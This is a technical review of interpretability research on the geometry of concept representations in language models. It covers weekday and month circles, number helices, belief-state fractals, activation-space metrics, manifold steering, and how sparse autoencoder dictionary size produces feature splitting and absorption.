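Engels and colleagues were the first to find circles of weekdays and months in language models, and they did so without choosing the concepts beforehand. They grouped sparse autoencoder atoms that had similar directions, then examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 small, one group's activations placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two other groups did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

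To distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features side by side, they call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with breeds of dog. The weekday circle was less reducible than typical groups by both measures. Knowing a day's position along one axis of a circle narrows down its position along the other, so the two axes are not independent.

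The two-dimensional plots hide some of the shape. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the Mistral activations for days and months in three dimensions and found that both loops also rise and fall in the third. In an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector, they found that colour names form a loop in the order of the colour wheel. The years in GPT-2 lie along an open, bending curve, and their distances along it from 1900 have a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order.

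Modell's probe gave a finer picture of time in Llama 2 7B. It used activations from the last token of each title with its creator, for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The activations best matched a function close to the year itself, but several other functions were readable, and after a rotation they roughly separated the decades. A second dataset of 17,381 places in the United States gave a surface, and functions on this surface picked out many individual states. Adding vectors from the time curve to an activation also changed the release year in the model's output.

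For numbers, the best-known proposal is the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025. A number a has the coordinates

( a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) ),

up to scale, so the first coordinate records its size and the other two its position in a cycle of length T. With T = 10, all numbers that end in the same digit have the same position on the circle. Other groups have reported circles for separate digits, or a plain line.

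In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared six shapes in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the three models where the helix was first reported. They read the activations at the equals sign in two-digit additions and multiplications that the models answered correctly. In all 338 comparisons that strongly supported one shape, that shape was either a torus, which combines two circles with different periods, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number.

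To test whether a shape belongs to the concept under study or comes from a related one, they removed the directions of related concepts from the activations and fitted the shape again. By their rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from related concepts. The rule is strict. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 follows from 3 × 7, so a shape for the last digit would be expected to fail. Still, the result is a reason to doubt claims that a circle or helix represents one arithmetic quantity.

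Tiblias and colleagues ran the widest comparison of shapes, using questions about time and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt described three people and asked which of them met a condition. A circle was the best fit for calendar dates in all five instruction-tuned models, an arc for the years of historical events, and a logarithmic line for durations. But when the question changed from who was first to who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt grouped the dates into separate clusters. The shape of a concept therefore depends on the task as well as on the layer and token.

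The scores of rival shapes were often close, and it took 500 resampled versions of the data to establish a clear winner for each task. For world cities in Llama 3.2 3B, the negative logarithm of the stress, where higher is better, was 2.29 for a sphere and 1.93 for a flat map. Shuffled labels gave much worse scores, so the method does not find a shape in arbitrary labelings. For durations, the same measure was about 0.5 with shuffled labels and 2.2 to 2.6 with the real ones. The evidence for some ordered structure is therefore much stronger than the evidence for one shape over a similar one.

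Researchers have found many other examples, including a curve for the number of characters in a line of text.

### Distances in a concept and lengths along a curve

Modell and colleagues give conditions under which the shape of a representation must match the shape of its concept. They treat the concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them, going the shorter way around the year. They assume that each value z has a direction φ(z) of length one, and that φ is continuous and one-to-one. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the representation has the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, though either may be bent.

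Lengths match under one further assumption, that for nearby values the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance between them. In symbols, φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²), where d is the distance from z to z′ and g decreases from g(0) = 1. For vectors of length one,

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2φ(z)·φ(z′) = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d².

A small step of size d in the concept is therefore a step of size √(−2g′(0)) · d in activation space, and the factor is the same everywhere. Adding up small steps along a path gives

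length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The formula does not give the straight-line distance between two distant points, which depends on how the curve bends. It does provide a test, for which Modell and colleagues estimated lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates of the year, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, but the fit was worse for colours.

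Years failed the test at first because recent years were too far apart. The fit improved to a correlation of 0.99 when the distance between two years was the difference in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. This distance is plausible, but it was chosen after a simpler one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than if the distance had been fixed in advance. The nearest-neighbour links can also connect separate stretches of a curve that pass close together, which makes the estimated lengths far too short.

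Modell and colleagues suggest that the curves bend through so many dimensions because bending makes more functions of the concept available to the next layer, which begins with a linear operation. If the weekdays lie on a flat circle, a linear readout with a threshold can separate Monday from the other six days, but not Monday and Thursday together from the rest. If the seven points spread over six dimensions, such a readout can separate any group of days from the others.

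### Curves from the statistics of words

The assumption that similarity depends only on distance could have its source in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from older models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from how often words appear near each other. If the vectors have enough dimensions, their dot products reproduce a matrix M with entries

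M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ),

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text and P_i is the frequency of word i. The entry is high for words that appear together more often than their frequencies alone would suggest.

Suppose that for two days of the week this entry depends only on how many days apart they are. As an invented example, let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Each row of the 7 × 7 matrix is then the row above shifted by one place. Now multiply the matrix by the list of values cos(2πnd/7), for d from 0 to 6. The days k steps before and after day d have the same weight C_k, and

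cos(2πn(d+k)/7) + cos(2πn(d−k)/7) = 2 cos(2πnk/7) cos(2πnd/7).

Every pair of days thus returns a multiple of the original cosine, so the whole product is the original list times a constant,

λ_n = C₀ + 2C₁ cos(2πn/7) + 2C₂ cos(4πn/7) + 2C₃ cos(6πn/7).

The list is an eigenvector of M, and the same argument works for sines. The constants are λ₁ = 1.25, λ₂ = 0.44 and λ₃ = 0.20. There is also a constant eigenvector, but it shifts all seven days equally and drops out when we subtract their mean. Since the learned vectors are the eigenvectors scaled by √λ_n, the coordinates of day d are

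0.60 cos(2πd/7), 0.60 sin(2πd/7), 0.36 cos(4πd/7), 0.36 sin(4πd/7), 0.24 cos(6πd/7), 0.24 sin(6πd/7).

The first two coordinates trace the weekday circle and account for 66% of the variance. In the next two, each day is about 103 degrees past the one before, so the days go around twice and appear in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. In the last two, the days go around three times. PCA puts the slowest wave first, so a two-dimensional plot shows a clean circle and a third dimension adds ripples. The derivation does not require a model to do arithmetic with days.

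For a concept with two ends, such as the years of history, Karkada and colleagues derive similar waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Together, these waves trace an open, rippled arc. For both months and years, the formulas closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted all the month–month entries from M, and the remaining statistics still put the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May"). They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of such words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

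The theory covers only fixed word vectors, not the context-dependent vectors in a transformer. It does not explain why the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, derived an exact shape before looking at any activations. They trained small transformers on text from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. To predict the next token, an ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state. If η is the row of these probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move that emits token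 x, then seeing x changes η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾𝟏),

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In one of their examples, a process emits 0, then 1, then a random binary digit, over and over. Before seeing any token, an observer gives each of the three hidden states probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, which is half as likely. The observer therefore gives probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next token is 0, the observer then gives probability 1/2 each to the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 coming next. Each such set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form the predicted shape.

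For a process called Mess3, the predicted shape is a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the activations, including in the 80% of the data held back from the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

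An observer who only needed to predict the next token could merge some beliefs. In the example above, the starting belief and the belief after "1, 0" both make 0 and 1 equally likely as the next token, but they give different predictions for later tokens. Shai and colleagues tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which agree about the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The close match required combining activations from all the layers, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs.

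Sarfati and colleagues tested the idea on a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, using their lists of random numbers. After about 100 numbers, the model gave next-number probabilities close to the true normal distribution. At layer 14, the activations formed one curve as the mean varied and another as the standard deviation varied. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 halfway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 more tokens. This is a weaker test than the fractal, because they knew the quantities but did not derive the curvature in advance. It still shows that similar structure can arise in a model that nobody trained on the process.

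### Concepts with no obvious distance

Days, years, colours and places have a natural distance, but Modell and colleagues see no reasonable starting point for defining one between emotions. It is unclear, for example, whether anger is closer to fear or to disgust. One could place emotions on scales such as pleasantness and intensity, but the fitted surface would then depend on that choice. They mention learning the distance from the activations instead, but do not know how to do this while keeping the result interpretable. Even for dates and colours, they found clear structure in the principal components they had left out, which suggests that the models represent similarities that a position on a circle does not capture.

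Karkada and colleagues' theory does not cover hierarchies, such as animal, mammal and dog. The belief-state calculation needs a known process with known hidden states, which we do not have for ordinary text. Supervised scaling can only rank shapes that people have already proposed, for labels they have already thought of. Goodfire needed an unsupervised method to find a group of activations ordered by how closely words rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire".

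## Choosing a distance by its effect on behaviour

Fitted curves give distances between the values of a concept, such as the length of the weekday loop from Monday to Thursday. But every length and angle in activation space depends on the coordinates. Suppose a layer produces the activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. We can change the first layer's weights so that it produces Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer still computes WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so the network's outputs stay the same.

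The shapes do not. If A stretches one axis of an ideal weekday circle by a factor of ten, the circle becomes a long ellipse. Seen from the centre, the angle between Monday and Tuesday falls from 51 to 7 degrees, and the angle between Tuesday and Wednesday grows to 149. (In a real transformer, the rescaling before each operation gets in the way unless A is a rotation or an extra step undoes A first.)

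A metric is a rule for lengths and angles. In coordinates, it is a symmetric matrix G. A small step v has squared length vᵀGv, and two steps u and v are perpendicular when uᵀGv = 0. The Euclidean metric is G = I, the identity matrix, and the network's outputs give no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. G can vary from point to point, and the shortest path between two points, called a geodesic, can then be curved.

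*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which coordinate changes leave them unchanged. Any invertible change preserves the number of dimensions that a cloud of activations spans. Only rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, participation ratios and nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension, and plain distances change even under uniform rescaling. The layer-by-layer profiles of dimension in language models therefore already assume a metric.

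How freely activations can be transformed without changing the network's behaviour depends on where they come from. Attention takes the dot product of a "query" vector from one token and a "key" vector from another, so any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled by a corresponding change to the keys. The cosines between keys can therefore change without affecting what the model computes. This change does not alter the residual stream. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one definite set of weights, so its Euclidean shapes are facts about that model. To claim anything more general, researchers would need to show that the shapes recur across training runs.

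### An inner product from the vocabulary

The coordinates of a language model's final vectors can be changed without changing its output at all. The model turns the text so far, x, into a final vector λ(x). It also has a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves all the dot products unchanged, so training cannot favour one set of coordinates over another.

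Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose a metric by a principle about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Separable concepts should be perpendicular, and an inner product that makes them so is a causal inner product. They further assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the other. One solution is then

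⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors γ. After a change of coordinates, C becomes ACAᵀ, and (Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v, so the result no longer depends on the coordinates. It is not the only solution. The principle leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to one for convenience.

This inner product also connects the vector used to measure a concept to the vector used to change it. If γ_W is the difference between the token vectors of "queen" and "king", then λ·γ_W measures gender in the final vector λ. Adding C⁻¹γ_W to λ should change gender without changing separable concepts such as language.

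The evidence for this inner product is weaker than it first appears. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and multiplying by C⁻¹ can also make directions closer to perpendicular. An inner product near zero is therefore poor evidence that two concepts are separable, although *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats it as such evidence.

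### Metrics from natural activations and from outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues set out two other metrics for intermediate layers. The first makes movement cheap where natural activations are common:

G(h) = I / (α e^(−E(h)) + β)

Here e^(−E(h)) is proportional to the density of activations at h, and α and β are positive constants. If the density is 1 on a circle of radius 1 and 0 elsewhere, with α = 9 and β = 1, lengths along the circle shrink by a factor of √10. The half-circle between two opposite points then has length 3.14/3.16 ≈ 0.99, while the straight line between them has length 2, so the geodesic follows the circle. But at any one point this metric is a multiple of I, so it scales all directions equally and preserves Euclidean angles.

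The second metric measures a step by how much it changes the output. If the final vector λ changes by a small amount Δ, the change in the output probabilities is

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. H, the Fisher information, is the covariance of the token vectors when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. With only two possible tokens, H is proportional to p(1 − p), so the same step has about 25 times the effect at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The causal inner product is closely related. Applied to λ instead of γ, its matrix is C, which is what H becomes when every token is equally likely.

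The Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which λ changes with each coordinate of h, lets us use H at an earlier layer. A small step δ at that layer changes λ by about Jδ, so its effect on the output is about ½δᵀ(JᵀHJ)δ. The matrix G = JᵀHJ is the pullback of the Fisher metric. The predicted effect doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen for h, because a change of coordinates turns δ into Aδ and J into JA⁻¹, which leaves Jδ the same. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared this prediction with the measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted values had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

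Wurgaft and colleagues start from the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q instead:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

For small changes, the KL divergence is about four times the square of the Hellinger distance, so both lead to the same metric up to a constant factor. The practical advantage of the Hellinger distance is that it becomes an ordinary straight-line distance once we take the square root of every probability.

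The choice of metric affects which direction to steer in. Suppose q is the gradient of a score for some concept, and we want to raise the score by ρ with as little change to the output as possible. The best step is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

For example, let q = (1, 1) and let G have 1 and 100 on its diagonal. The step along q that raises the score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), and half its squared length under G is ½(0.25 + 25) = 12.6. The best step is about (0.99, 0.01), which reduces this to 0.5. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and measured the unwanted change in the probabilities of all other tokens. Replacing G with the identity matrix made this unwanted change larger by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers.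 The identity matrix did better than G in 13 to 30% of cases.

The midpoint between two activations depends on the geometry. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, compared two midpoints in a model that matches captions to images. Averaging the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" raised the probability of images that suit both captions, such as a black-and-white dog. They also averaged in coordinates where each point is the expected value of γ under the model's probabilities. That midpoint gave a mixture, with some probability on black dogs and some on white ones. Their theory applies directly only to vectors that feed a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

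### Steering along the weekday loop

Wurgaft and colleagues used these ideas to test whether the weekday loop affects behaviour. They also studied months, letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and ages ("Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?"). For each, they reduced the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 principal components and fitted a spline through the centroids. They then averaged the output probabilities for each answer, took square roots and fitted a second spline. For weekdays, the outputs also form a ring, because the model assigns most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours.

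They compared the two curves in three ways:

- **Distances.** They correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve, then did the same with straight-line distances between activations.
- **Steering.** For every pair of values, they moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. At each step they computed −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the model's output and q is the nearest point on the output curve. This is zero if the two match. Adding it up along the path gives an "energy", which is low when the outputs resemble those the model produces without interference.
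- **The reverse experiment.** They started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using an R² that equals 1 for a perfect match.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
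| Energy, along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² of the path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations are the weakest of the three results, though the most striking. Both splines pass through the values in an order the researchers supplied, so distance along either curve grows with the number of steps between two values. Two unrelated curves with roughly even spacing would therefore also give a correlation close to 1.

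Steering is a better test because it changes the model's computation. Steering from Monday to Thursday along the loop moved probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an interactive version of the weekday experiment, also shows the straight path putting probability on words that are not days. On average, the energy was 2.8 times lower along the curve. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since the curve passes through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids, where the model should give ordinary Tuesday and Wednesday outputs.

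The reverse experiment avoids that problem because the search aimed only at the outputs. It still found paths that bend like the activation curve, although the match for ages is loose. The search also covered only the first 32 of the 64 components used for the curve, which makes a match somewhat easier.

The method extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over them, so that it had to learn the layout from the prompt. Distances on the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the vertical position on the grid and had little effect on the horizontal position.

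They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Activations for the car's position lie on a curve that folds back on itself, because the wall on one side and the goal on the other look alike to the network. Distances along this curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.06. However, the "output" here was position probabilities that they calculated from the same activations, so the 0.99 is not independent evidence. The predicted frames are more convincing, because moving the activations along the curve made the car move smoothly up the hill, while moving them along the straight line made it blur and then jump to its destination.

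### Learning the metric without labels

The splines require a label for every prompt and a known order of the labels. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replace both with a small network called a Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoder. The network turns each activation h into a short code φ(h). Training makes the straight-line distance between two codes match the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. If J_φ is the Jacobian of φ, the learned metric is

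G(h) = J_φᵀJ_φ + εI,

where the small term εI gives some length to directions that φ ignores. The researchers choose a list of tokens, such as the seven day names, but do not supply their order or the answer to any prompt.

For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated the exact pullback metric. The paths from the two metrics differed by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and each took about 30 seconds to find with the learned metric and three minutes with the exact one. They then repeated the steering comparison on all four tasks, with these energies (on a different scale from the earlier ones):

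| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline with labels | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The learned metric gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages, which have 22 and 91 possible answers. More surprisingly, the spline hardly differed from the straight line, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that the spline had a clear advantage. The discrepancy may be partly because Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model.

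Their comparison is also uneven, because the straight-line and spline paths changed only 64 components of the activation, while the learned paths replaced all 4,096 coordinates. For weekdays, the intended day was the model's top prediction at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs with the straight-line and spline paths, and for 76% with the learned paths. Versions of the autoencoder that worked with 64 components did no better than the straight line, so the improvement may come from replacing the whole activation rather than from the metric. Oozeer and colleagues leave the obvious control, a straight line through all 4,096 coordinates, to future work.

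### Comparing models by their outputs

Distances between outputs can also be used to compare models that have no coordinates in common. Picozzi gave ten models the same passages, computed the distance between each model's next-token probabilities for every pair of passages, and checked whether these distances ranked the pairs in the same order across models. The models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included recurrent networks as well as transformers. The average rank correlation was 0.88. For Euclidean distances between activations, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last. Randomly stretching the activation coordinates without changing the outputs steadily lowered the agreement between activation distances and had no effect on the agreement between output distances.

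High agreement between outputs is partly to be expected when the models all predict text well. Picozzi proves that the smaller two models' prediction errors are, the closer their output distances must be. The 0.88 therefore reflects language and how well the models have learned it much more than what happens inside them. The similarity between their internal shapes still has to be measured, and the 0.62 depends on the Euclidean metric.

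The pullback metric normally changes with every prompt, but Picozzi averaged it over a set of reference prompts to obtain steering updates that also worked on new prompts. These updates disturbed the model's behaviour on the reference prompts less than Euclidean updates did.

### Training a model towards a shape

If a shape in activation space affects behaviour, improving the shape might improve the behaviour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 36.3% of them correctly, and its errors began when the sum of the month's number and the offset exceeded 12.

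Feucht and colleagues had found that the model answers these questions by ordinary addition (June is 6, and 6 + 4 = 10) and places the numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Todd and colleagues therefore used circles like these as the target shape, rather than a circle of twelve months, and worked at layer 18, where the addition takes place. For each value v of the month or offset, and for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 20, they trained the model to move the average activation towards the point at angle 2πv/T on a circle. A second term in the training loss controlled how far individual activations scattered around the average. The loss did not include the model's answers.

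Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. Both kinds of training used only sums up to 24, while the test included sums up to 96.

The second task was to break lines of text at a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a helix. Training towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it further, to 4.6, even though it barely improved the helix. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the original model, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after training towards the helix.

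Todd and colleagues then copied the sharpened coordinates from the fine-tuned models into the original one. This raised accuracy on months only to 37.3% and reduced the line-breaking error only to 12.9 characters. For months, they recovered most of the improvement by instead copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. The shape is thus a usable training target, but most of the gain came from changes outside the coordinates the loss targeted.

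These results also limit what the months loop at layer 28 can explain. The loop is a good guide to steering the answer, but the model appears to have computed that answer ten layers earlier by a different method.

### What a pulled-back metric leaves out

In all four of the main language tasks, the concept is also the answer, and the possible answers are few and have a known order, so the output curve is easy to draw. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that refusal, flattery and persuasion have no such list of answers, and that their effects are spread over many tokens. They also did not steer any intermediate quantity that the model uses to reach an answer.

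The result also depends on which outputs the researchers choose. Seven days and one "other" category give seven independent probabilities, so at any point the pullback metric can measure movement in at most seven of the 4,096 dimensions. Steps in the remaining dimensions have only the small, arbitrary length ε. Adding the names of months, or using the full vocabulary, can make some of these steps long.

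The Fisher metric is also limited to very small steps. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience in which one neuron's response rises steadily with a stimulus and another's rises and then falls at the same rate. If the noise is equal, the two have the same Fisher information everywhere, but the second neuron gives the same response to two very different stimuli. Azeglio and colleagues therefore blur the stimulus by increasing amounts, calculate the Fisher information at each amount and add up the results. The total is larger for the steadily rising response, and half the total's average equals the information the neuron carries about the stimulus.

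Distances based on the next token can also miss information that a model holds for predicting later tokens. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained represent differences between beliefs that imply the same next-token distribution, and a metric pulled back from that distribution cannot detect those differences.

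## How the size of a sparse dictionary sets the resolution

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike the methods that fit a curve to a known concept. It takes activation vectors from ordinary text and learns a dictionary of directions, or atoms, so that every activation is close to a sum of a few of them. Researchers then interpret each atom by reading the inputs that activate it. They must choose the number of atoms before training, and this choice affects which distinctions they find.

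### The encoder, the decoder and the two dials

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Apart from a detail about how the constant terms enter, an activation x passes through two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

The first step is the encoder. It computes one number f_i for each atom, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the atoms d_i, which all have length one. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

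‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most of the f_i to zero. The atoms need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every f_i and double every d_i, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A common later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values of f_i for each input.

A sparse dictionary can vary in its number of atoms and in how many of them are active on a typical input. Researchers set the second number directly through k or indirectly through λ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) mainly varied the first. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 atoms on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the average number of active atoms per token stayed between 35 and 44. The mean squared error fell from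 2.72 in the smallest dictionary to 1.14 in the largest.

### One atom becomes several

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 atoms, had one atom for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The 4,096-atom dictionary had three. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most, they found readable text. The 16,384-atom dictionary had many more base64 atoms.

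In feature splitting, the narrower atoms can differ in their effects as well as in what activates them. For instance, an atom that fires on digits supports another digit as the next token less than the other atoms do, because the tokenizer would already have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries represent the same features less specifically. If so, the exact size matters little, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one. But they saw atoms merge as well as split between one size and the next, so the dictionaries do not form a simple tree.

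### Absorption

Splitting does little harm if the narrower atoms are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a dictionary with one atom for tokens that start with "L" and another for tokens that start with "l". The paper also describes feature absorption, a problem that is harder to notice.

Researchers trained linear classifiers to read the first letter of a token from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and then looked for atoms that detected the same letters. In one dictionary of about 16,000 atoms, an atom was active on most tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no false alarms and no misses, was 0.81. But it was inactive on the token "short", where a different atom, active on "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. The second atom's cosine with the classifier's "starts with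 S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

To test whether the model relied on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed the "short" atom from the activation. The model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they left the atom's "starts with S" component in place and removed only the rest, there was no significant effect.

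Absorption happens because it lowers the loss. Suppose that a_S and a_short are perpendicular directions of length one, and that the token "short" has the activation a_S + a_short. If the autoencoder uses one atom for each direction, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If it uses a single atom that points along a_S + a_short, it reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower when the S atom stays inactive on "short". In a simulation with four perpendicular features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

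Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active atoms. Their measure probably misses cases, since it requires the main atom to be completely inactive and a single other atom to dominate. Absorption is a particular problem when an atom is used as an alarm, because the atom can look right on every example a person checks and still miss arbitrary cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to evaluate a new design. Other researchers have tried nested dictionaries, in which a small set of broad atoms has to work without the rest.

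### The case against canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones.

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to insert atoms from a larger dictionary, one at a time, and measure the reconstruction error. In one such experiment, inserting an atom usually reduced the error if its cosine with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Inserting more similar atoms usually increased the error, because the dictionary then contained the same information twice, but replacing their counterparts with them avoided this problem. Of the 1,536 atoms in one dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary therefore leaves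 some things out altogether and describes others more coarsely.

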